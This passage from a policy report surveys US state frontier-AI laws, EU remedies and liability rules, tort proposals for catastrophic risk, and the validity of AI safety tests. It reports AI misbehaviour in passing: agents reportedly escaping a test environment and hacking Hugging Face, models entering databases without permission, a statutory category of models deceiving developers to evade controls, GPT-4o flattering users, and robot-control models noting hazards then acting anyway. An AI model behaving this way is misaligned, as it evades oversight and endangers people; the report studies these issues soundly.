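The United States has no comparable federal law, but three states have passed laws on frontier developers. All three define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table draws on AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) for SB 315.

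| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| What the developer publishes | A safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that it happened |
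| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The framework must cover the developer's danger thresholds and safeguards, how it protects unreleased models, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must follow the framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can enforce.

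Such a law covers unwilling companies and adds a penalty, but it still lets each company choose most of the criteria. A developer that writes a demanding framework is easier to fine than one that writes a vague one, which encourages vagueness. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment.

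Illinois goes furthest because it requires an outside audit. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains each failure, recommends improvements, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. Illinois is the first state to require such audits of frontier developers, although New York City already requires audits of some hiring software. The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws.

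An auditor in Illinois could expose a developer that ignores its own framework, but a developer with a weak framework could still pass the audit. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, although frontier AI still lacks detailed criteria of that kind.

The three states' fines are low. A first violation in any of them carries a $1 million fine, while the EU's 3 percent fine would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. An AAL-2 audit could cost more than $1 million, so a developer in Illinois might save money in the first year by skipping it. New York originally planned fines of $10 million and $30 million but cut them to bring its law closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Only the state attorney general can sue for these fines, so people harmed by a model have to rely on other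 law, such as product liability.

### Which incidents count

A shorter deadline is useful only if the incident is one that the developer has to report. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and the result is death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
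- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test that was meant to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm, and only the fourth covers a near miss. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. New York's definitions are the same, so its 72-hour deadline would not have applied either.

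Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses. A model that hacks a real company during a test is a clear near miss, and a law meant mainly to collect evidence about dangerous AI should have covered it. A broader definition would produce more reports of trivial events, but officials can sort those more easily than they can guess at incidents nobody reported.

State reporting laws also do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep, as LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. A company could file its report on time and then lose the event logs that would show what its agent did.

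### The first year of SB 53

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put SB 53 into practice. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now serious and documented, because models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. They call the law a "critical first step" and expect such incidents to become more frequent.

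The study's title comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped the law. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues find that this checking still needs improvement. California has to build up the organizations that can evaluate models and make sure officials get enough information about serious incidents. It also has to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces better AI.

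There is still little evidence on how well companies have complied. California's first official report on critical incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymous totals, and the law exempts the underlying reports from public records requests. If the total is zero, readers will not be able to tell whether the year was safe or the definition of a critical incident was too narrow.

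Governor Gavin Newsom's administration considers SB 53 insufficient. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents its November 18 recommendations, under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. These proposals would take the choice of criteria away from the companies, but most of them need new legislation. Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests, annual audits and the ability to shut a model down.

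### Federal testing without published standards

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

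The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Without it, outsiders cannot tell which tests officials run or what result would block a release. Government testers may well have found and fixed real dangers, but a customer who learns that a model passed through the framework cannot know what that means. The state laws have the opposite problem, because their requirements are public but they give officials little power over a release.

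### Verification organizations and an industry standards body

Several proposals would create new institutions to check AI systems. California's SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent verification organizations, private bodies that would assess AI systems and models for safety. According to the Transparency Coalition, another California law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from offering AI audits. The coalition also reports that Virginia has ordered a study of licensing.

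Neither California law requires a developer to hire one of these assessors. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that the SB 813 process is voluntary, that criteria for assessors are due by May 1, 2027, and that the register starts in 2029. If someone later sues a developer that has undergone an assessment, the result gives the developer some help in court because it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. Newsom has told agencies to carry out both laws faster, but unless they do, Illinois will need its first auditors a year before California's register opens.

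AI companies have suggested a body closer to the industry. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA, which the securities industry funds and a federal agency supervises, writes rules for brokers, examines them and can expel them. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht cites. OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work.

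An industry body could change its tests quickly and hire specialists at salaries that a government agency cannot match. But FINRA has influence over brokers because most firms that deal with the public must join it and it can punish them. An AI body without those powers would be another voluntary scheme that its largest members might control.

### Objections and replies

Opponents of detailed rules often argue that AI changes too fast for them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with mandatory transparency for this reason. Supporters of public rules reply that a law can set duties and leave the technical details to standards that are easier to revise. SB 53, for example, requires a yearly review of its definitions, which matters because a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The delay in Europe's standards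 counts against this reply, since the technical details took longer than the law. But the pace of change is a weak objection to duties to report incidents or admit auditors, which do not depend on current technology.

Rules also cost money and may delay products. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 report listed by GovAI, says that companies have sometimes released models late in those markets or not at all. The AI Act probably doesn't fully explain this, because the United Kingdom has no equivalent. Supporters add that the American laws spare small companies most of the burden, and that a developer with over $500 million in revenue can afford an audit. This argument is less convincing for the EU's high-risk rules, which also apply to a small vendor with one benefits assistant, although the Act gives small firms simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines.

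Governments may lack staff who can judge frontier models. The Carnegie study offers a small example of the competition for them. One co-author now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another has gone to Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has gone to OpenAI. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, which should help to pay for staff. Officials can also rely on approved private assessors if they know enough to notice a bad assessment.

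The most serious worry may be concentrated power. A government that can block a model could use that power to punish a company it dislikes, favor a competitor, or obtain a model for its own use. Supporters of public rules reply that the largest developers already hold great power over the technology, and that voters cannot remove their executives. They also distinguish public rules from official discretion. A company can challenge a published standard in court or show that it has met the standard, but it has much less to go on when officials object to a release without saying what would satisfy them. California's proposed shutdown power should therefore come with a written definition of an emergency, a time limit, and a quick appeal to a judge.

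## The view that people harmed need a remedy they can use

A company that dislikes a regulator's decision can hire lawyers and appeal, but someone who loses a €900 heating subsidy because of an AI agent's mistake usually can't afford a lawyer and may not know that an AI agent was involved. People who put remedy first think work on AI assurance has neglected those in this position, because most of it aims to prevent harm and offers little once harm has happened.

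### What remedy adds to prevention

Some harm remains even when prevention works as promised. If the city's assistant answers 96 percent of questions correctly and residents ask it 50,000 questions in a winter, it will give 2,000 wrong answers. An auditor would be right to confirm the city's claim of 95 percent accuracy, but that would not help the people who got the wrong answers.

The people affected are also often the first to notice a failure. An applicant knows her own income and can see that a refusal makes no sense, while the agency sees only that the case was closed on time. But people can't complain about a system they have never heard of. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, and the public learned of it only in October 2018. A single refusal may also look like bad luck. When hiring software at the tutoring company iTutorGroup rejected more than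 200 qualified applicants because of their age, each saw only their own rejection. Complaints reveal this kind of fault only if somebody collects and compares them.

Liability scholars add that having to pay for harm changes what companies do beforehand. Suppose a fault will cost 1,000 people €500 each, and fixing it before launch would cost €200,000. A company that expects to compensate everyone faces a bill of €500,000, so it fixes the fault. If only one person in ten manages to claim, the bill falls to €50,000 and leaving the fault is cheaper. A right to compensation therefore has much less effect on companies if it is too hard to use.

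### One wrong refusal and five remedies

Suppose a benefits agency lets an AI agent decide claims for a heating subsidy. On January 14 the agent refuses a claim from Anna Novak, who rents a room and earns €22,300 a year. The income limit rose from €21,000 to €23,500 on January 1, but the agent used last year's table. The agent also cancels her discounted electricity tariff, which depends on the subsidy. An officer approves the refusal.

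Novak needs several different things from the agency:

- **Explanation.** The agency tells her that the agent compared her income with a limit of €21,000. A letter that says only "income too high" would not let her spot the mistake.
- **Appeal to a person.** Someone who did not handle the case looks at it afresh and has the authority to change the result.
- **Reversal.** The agency pays the €900 and restores her tariff.
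- **Repair.** Staff remove the old table, check that the agent now uses the new one, and look for other people it wrongly refused.
- **Compensation.** The agency pays for losses that the reversal does not undo, such as interest on money she borrowed to heat her room.

An agency can provide some of these without the others. It could pay Novak as soon as she complains and leave the old table in place, or it could replace the table and never write to the people it had already refused.

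### The records that make a remedy possible

Each remedy depends on records that the agency has to make at the time of the decision.

| Record | What it contains in Novak's case | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The release that the supplier installed on January 10 | Repair: engineers cannot repeat the decision with the same model, so they may blame the new release |
| Instructions | The agency's order to use "the income table in the rules folder" | Repair: nobody can tell whether the agent disobeyed or the folder was out of date |
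| Documents retrieved | Last year's income table | Explanation: the agency cannot say which limit the agent applied. It also cannot search for other cases that used the table |
| Actions taken | The refusal, the letter, and the canceled tariff | Reversal: Novak gets her €900 but goes on paying too much for electricity |
| Human sign-off | The officer's name, what the screen showed, and four seconds of viewing time | Appeal: her case may go back to the same officer, and she cannot show that the human check was a formality |
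| Time | January 14, 10:42 | Reversal and compensation: nobody can prove which year's limit applied or how long she went without the money |

Asking the agent why it refused the claim is a poor substitute for these records. A language model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision, and a rerun may give a different answer even with the same model.

Staff use the same records to find the other people harmed. They search for every decision since January 1 in which the agent retrieved the old table and find 1,840. They recalculate each one with the new limit and find that 212 refusals were wrong. If the agency had not recorded which documents the agent retrieved, it would have to reopen every refusal from that winter or wait for people to complain. Even a perfect search would miss residents who asked the website assistant about the limit, got last year's figure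 and never applied, because the agency made no decision about them.

### Event logs, rollback and withdrawal

An event log stores these records automatically. Each time the agent reads a document, calls a tool or gets an approval, the system adds an entry with the time and the case number. A well-designed log also includes in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that later changing or deleting an entry breaks the chain. This protects only what the system recorded. If the agent canceled the tariff through a connection that nobody had set up to log, the cancellation will be missing even though the chain is intact.

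Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU postponed these and other duties to December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Six months is a short time to keep the logs, because Novak might notice her missing tariff only when she gets her annual electricity bill. But the logs contain details of people's income and health, which data protection law forbids keeping for longer than necessary. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full logs until the deadlines for appeals and lawsuits have passed, and after that to keep only a list, without names, of which model version and documents the agent used in each case.

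Rollback means returning to an earlier version of a system, as OpenAI did when its GPT-4o update began to flatter users. It works only if the old version still exists and is still compatible with the databases and tools around it. If a city rents its model, the supplier may have retired the old version. Rollback also does not undo actions the system has already taken. In Novak's case it would not stop the errors either, because the fault was in the rules folder and the older model would have read the same table.

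Withdrawal takes a product off the market, and a recall also disables copies customers already have. A developer can do both with a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Before switching off its agent, the benefits agency would need enough officers to decide claims by hand, or everyone's subsidy would be late. The agency should also keep a sealed copy of the withdrawn system, because investigators may need it to work out what went wrong.

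### Rights to an explanation and an appeal

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people some of these remedies. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires it or the person has explicitly agreed, but the person then has the right to give her side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Public agencies more often rely on an exception for decisions that a law authorizes, and that law must include its own safeguards. Article 82 lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the GDPR.

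The word "solely" creates a loophole, because the agency can point to the officer who approved Novak's refusal. European data protection authorities say human involvement must be meaningful, and four seconds of viewing time would be good evidence that it was not. The Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

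In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). In the case, C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

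For Novak, that could be a single sentence: "We would have approved your claim if you had earned €21,000 or less." She could compare the figure with the published limit and see the mistake at once. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

The AI Act adds two rights. Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account but does not award compensation. Article 86, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86*, requires the deployer, here the agency, to give people "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies to decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, even if a human took part. The European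 consumer organization BEUC, which campaigned for this right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law gives no such right, and AlgoSoc reads this as giving precedence to the GDPR. Timing is also a problem. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026, did not change. Article 86 is not in the chapter that lawmakers postponed, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk are. An agency could therefore argue that no system on the list legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right yet.

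### The new European product liability rules

From December 9, 2026, people in the EU should find it easier to claim compensation for harm from software. *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985 and explicitly covers software, including AI. Liability is strict, so an injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but she must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

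Suppose a company sells an app that calculates insulin doses. After an update in March 2027, the app calculates a dose that is far too high for one user. She takes the dose, spends a week in hospital and sues.

She first gives the court enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a screenshot of the dose and her hospital records. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, for example its logs and test results, and to present it in an understandable form. The court must also protect trade secrets, and it may order only necessary and proportionate disclosure.

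If the company refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. It presumes the same if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. If she gets the evidence but the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The company may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

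The company controlled the update, so it cannot avoid liability by showing that the app was sound when it first went on sale. The same applies if the defect was the lack of a necessary safety update. The company can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, a defense that may become common in cases involving language models. The user normally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The claim expires after ten years, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear.

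These time limits fit badly with the AI Act's rules on logs. A company that deletes its logs after six months may have complied with the Act, although the user has another two and a half years to sue. The directive's duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it is unclear whether the user could benefit from the presumption if the logs no longer exist. If lawmakers want people to use this remedy, they should require companies to keep logs for at least as long as the normal period for bringing a claim.

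Novak could not use the directive. It covers death and injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of private data. A refused benefit is a purely financial loss, so she depends on the agency's appeal process, the GDPR and her country's administrative law. Companies cannot claim under the directive either, so it would not have helped Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents hacked it. Those agents were also in testing, and a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service.

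### Twenty-seven national laws

An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing theirs. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in the summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8 and the government published it on October 27, but that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on December 4.

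The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, which the EU corrected from December 9 in the original text. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company. Judges should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite a statute that plainly conflicts with it.

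The national laws will also differ a little. For instance, Finland will not allow the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products. Reed Smith also reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger a presumption, which may conflict with the directive.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered some of the remaining gaps. It applied to claims based on fault and would have let courts presume that a company's breach of a legal duty, such as one under the AI Act, led to the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament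 wanted a new law, which one of them said should also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, who led the parliament's work on the AI Act amendment, replied that the Act was already a full rulebook. This does not really answer them, since the Act sets duties for companies but gives injured people no right to compensation.

### Claims in the United States

An American who sues over harm from an AI product usually claims negligence, product liability or both. For negligence, she has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. Proving a lack of care is hard when the industry has few agreed standards, and she may need expensive experts to say what a careful developer would have done. Product liability does not always require proof of carelessness, but if she claims the design was defective, many states expect her to describe a feasible, safer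 design.

American courts have also long disagreed about whether software is a product, a question the EU directive settles. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but the decision does not bind other courts.

In other respects an American claimant is better off. She can demand a wide range of documents from the company before trial, her lawyer may work for a share of the award, and thousands of people can often sue together. A jury can sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish and deter. European claimants get more help with proof but often have to pay the other side's legal costs if they lose. American product liability law would not help Novak either, because it mostly excludes purely financial losses.

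Congress may change some of this. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by several senators to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when others misuse the models or when the models carry out attacks on their own.

### Insurance and its AI exclusions

Winning in court is of little use if the vendor can't pay. A vendor with €200,000 in the bank can't pay a €2 million judgment, so many victims depend on the vendor's liability insurance. An insurer can also make systems safer before anyone is harmed, by charging less to a vendor that keeps good logs or refusing to cover one that has never had an outside test.

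Insurers are wary of AI, partly because they have little data on past losses and because so many products share a few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 vendors, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a €100,000 claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or €10 million, and the total will rarely be far from that. If all the vendors rent the same model, a single fault could produce 10,000 claims in a week, or €1 billion.

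Some insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A vendor may assume that its ordinary policy covers the assistant it sells and discover the exclusion only after a claim. Specialized AI policies exist but have their own limits. The EU directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, although it allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot collect from anyone.

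### When the cause is hard to prove

Critics of liability doubt that victims of AI can often prove what caused their harm, partly because several companies may be involved. The benefits agency may blame its vendor, the vendor may blame the model's developer, and the developer may say that the vendor misused the model. EU law deals with this fairly well for injuries that the directive covers. An injured person can claim the whole amount from any liable company, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves.

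Statistical harm is harder to remedy. Suppose a hiring filter raises the rejection rate for older applicants from 60 percent to 75 percent. Of every 100 older applicants, it rejects 75, including 15 who would otherwise have gone through. The chance that the filter caused any one of these rejections is therefore 15 in 75, or 20 percent. A court that asks whether the filter "more likely than not" caused each rejection would deny all 75 claims, even though the filter harmed 15 of the applicants.

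A presumption that depends on the cause being likely does not solve this problem, because the probability here is only 20 percent. Discrimination law works better. In the EU, once the facts suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. Courts could also hear the 75 claims together and award each person a fifth of their loss. Some legal systems already make partial awards like this when negligence deprives someone of a chance. Individual lawsuits are therefore a poor remedy for this kind of harm, but the objection is much less persuasive against collective ones.

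### When the harm is too large to pay for

No court can compensate people for a catastrophe that kills millions or bankrupts everyone responsible. The limit on what a company can pay also weakens its incentive to be careful. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million. But a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than $50 billion, so its expected cost is only $500,000.

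The best-known answer comes from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes punitive damages that would impose this missing liability before a disaster happens. They would apply when a system does limited harm in a way that could have led to a disaster, for example when an agent escapes its developer's control and shuts down a hospital's computers for a day. If the model above has a 1 percent chance of causing such a case, the award would have to be about $10 billion to create an expected liability of $100 million. The company would then have a reason to spend up to about that much on removing the risk.

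*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the argument, identifies two obstacles in current American law: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only within narrow limits. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the actual loss would be constitutional. If the hospital lost $50 million, that would allow about $450 million, less than a twentieth of what the calculation requires.

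Weil would address the first gap through strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite, where the law makes people pay for damage however careful they were. To ensure that developers can pay, the framework also requires insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026). American nuclear operators already have to carry private insurance and contribute to a common fund after a large accident. An AI insurance requirement would need careful drafting. For example, if a developer could buy cover from an insurer it owned, no outsider would have a reason to examine the risk.

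The calculation is the weakest part of the proposal. Nobody knows whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000, which would make the award $10 billion, or 1 in a million, which would make it $1 billion. Juries would have to choose between figures that experts cannot defend. Still, a company that now ignores almost all of this risk would probably behave better if it had to account for even a rough estimate of it.

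Weil accepts that companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the large danger behind them. Weil therefore proposes making the award depend heavily on whether precautions against the small accident would also reduce the chance of the disaster. An agent that escapes its developer's control would lead to a large award, but a chatbot that gives dangerous advice about wiring a lamp would not.

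Other scholars think that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues instead that only liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers create risks for other people without paying for them. But Weil concedes, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability cannot make the leading developer pay for harm that results from pushing its competitors into a race. It also works badly for disasters that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller harms that could be taken to court.

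## Can current tests support the claims made from them?

All five views rely on tests. Developers publish test scores, safety cases cite them as evidence, auditors rerun the tests, and the EU's AI Act requires vendors to test high-risk systems against thresholds set in advance. The remedy view depends on tests least, because an agency can compensate someone for a wrong refusal without a test, but the agency still needs tests to find out whether a repair worked. If a test does not measure what people think it does, publishing the score will spread the error, and even an honest auditor who reruns the test will repeat it.

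### What a score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A written driving exam is a good test of whether someone knows the traffic rules but a poor test of whether she can park. With AI, validity problems often arise when someone tests a model in one setting and uses the results to make claims about another.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured how large this gap can be by giving six leading models eleven tasks in which something in the scene made a harmless-sounding instruction dangerous. In one, someone asks a kitchen robot to clear a knife off a cutting board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. The study presented each task in six ways, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated robot arm. The model always had the information that revealed the hazard.

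The six models chose the dangerous action in 14 percent of runs in chat and 47 percent when they controlled a robot arm. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2 percent to 80 percent, so its chat score would have been a very poor guide to whether it could safely control a robot. But the increase came entirely from the three models whose weights anyone can download. The other three, from OpenAI and Anthropic, were about as safe with the arm as in chat. A chat test may therefore be good enough for some models, but identifying them required running the robot test too.

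The test's design also affected the results. When a model refused, a scripted operator pressed it up to three times to go ahead, and 41 percent of all unsafe runs happened only after this pressure. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have counted those runs as safe. A robot that refused every instruction would get a perfect safety score, so Alt included harmless versions of the tasks. The two OpenAI models left 20 and 28 percent of these unfinished when they controlled the arm, compared with 9 to 12 percent for the other four.

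*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Only about half of the benchmark articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended property, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27 percent used some material because it was easy to get, which can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a mathematics exam written for people without calculators uses easy numbers, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model will handle awkward ones. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

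Scores can be misread even when a test is built from real work. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real faults in open-source software and marks the results automatically. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review AI-written fixes without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the automatic tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68 percent of a set of human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so METR does not conclude that they were incapable of acceptable work. But anyone who took a score of 60 percent to mean "solves 60 percent of real problems" would have greatly overestimated how many of the fixes maintainers would accept.

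Faulty tests can also make a system look less capable than it is. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) looks at tasks that every model fails in a benchmark for AI agents. The models may lack the skill, or the task may omit necessary information, run in a broken environment, or have a marking program that rejects correct answers. A regulator who took all these failures as proof that models lack a dangerous skill could underestimate the risk.

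### Abilities and tendencies

Testing what a system can do requires different conditions from testing what it tends to do. One genuine success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure proves little unless the testers tried hard to make the model succeed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute let models process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million in simulated cyberattacks, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still improving at the highest limit. To support a claim that a model cannot do something, like the one in the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case, testers need to give the model at least the tools and time that a determined user would.

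A tendency is how often a system does something when it could also do something else. To measure it, testers need conditions that resemble ordinary use. In 73 percent of the unsafe runs in *SayDo*, the model pointed out the hazard and then went ahead anyway. A quiz about laboratory safety would have missed this problem, because it would have tested only whether the model could recognize the danger.

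People who confuse what a model can do with what it usually does can make mistakes in both directions. A test designed to draw out a model's best performance is weak evidence of how it behaves on a normal day, and evaluators can learn little about what a criminal could get out of the same model from a trial with 1,000 polite customers.

### What a clean test can prove

Dangerous tendencies are often rare, so a test may miss them and find no failures. Such a result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and a short calculation shows how much assurance it provides.

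Let *p* be the chance that the system fails on any one run, and *n* the number of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that one succeeds is 1 − *p*, and the chance that they all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which a test would come out clean only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

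This is the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate. When *n* is large, it is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, with a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 percent | 95 million |
| 300 | 1 percent | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

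*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, uses the same formula. The exact number of clean runs needed is 29 for a limit of 10 percent, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. If one of 300 runs fails, the limit rises from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

A clean test of 300 runs cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 100 uses, though the true rate may be far lower, or even zero. Whether the remaining doubt is acceptable depends on how much harm the failures would do. A thousand bad recipes a day would hurt almost nobody, but a thousand large insulin overdoses would be a disaster.

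Asking three million short questions is easy, but the same number of hour-long agent tasks would take one copy of the agent about 340 years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel could reduce that to under two weeks. Deciding whether each run failed is usually harder than running the tasks, because a person or a reliable program has to examine the result.

Engineers who understand a system's design can support stronger claims than testing alone allows. In the payment example, the gateway's $10,000 rule was short enough to read in full. Nobody can yet read a language model that way, so claims about its behavior depend much more on the number and quality of the tests.

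### Why real runs break the assumptions

The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of failing and that runs do not affect each other. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the equal-chance assumption as a simple approach within a method that mechanical and electrical engineers have long used. AI tests seldom meet the equal-chance assumption, though tests on a batch of identical switches may come close.

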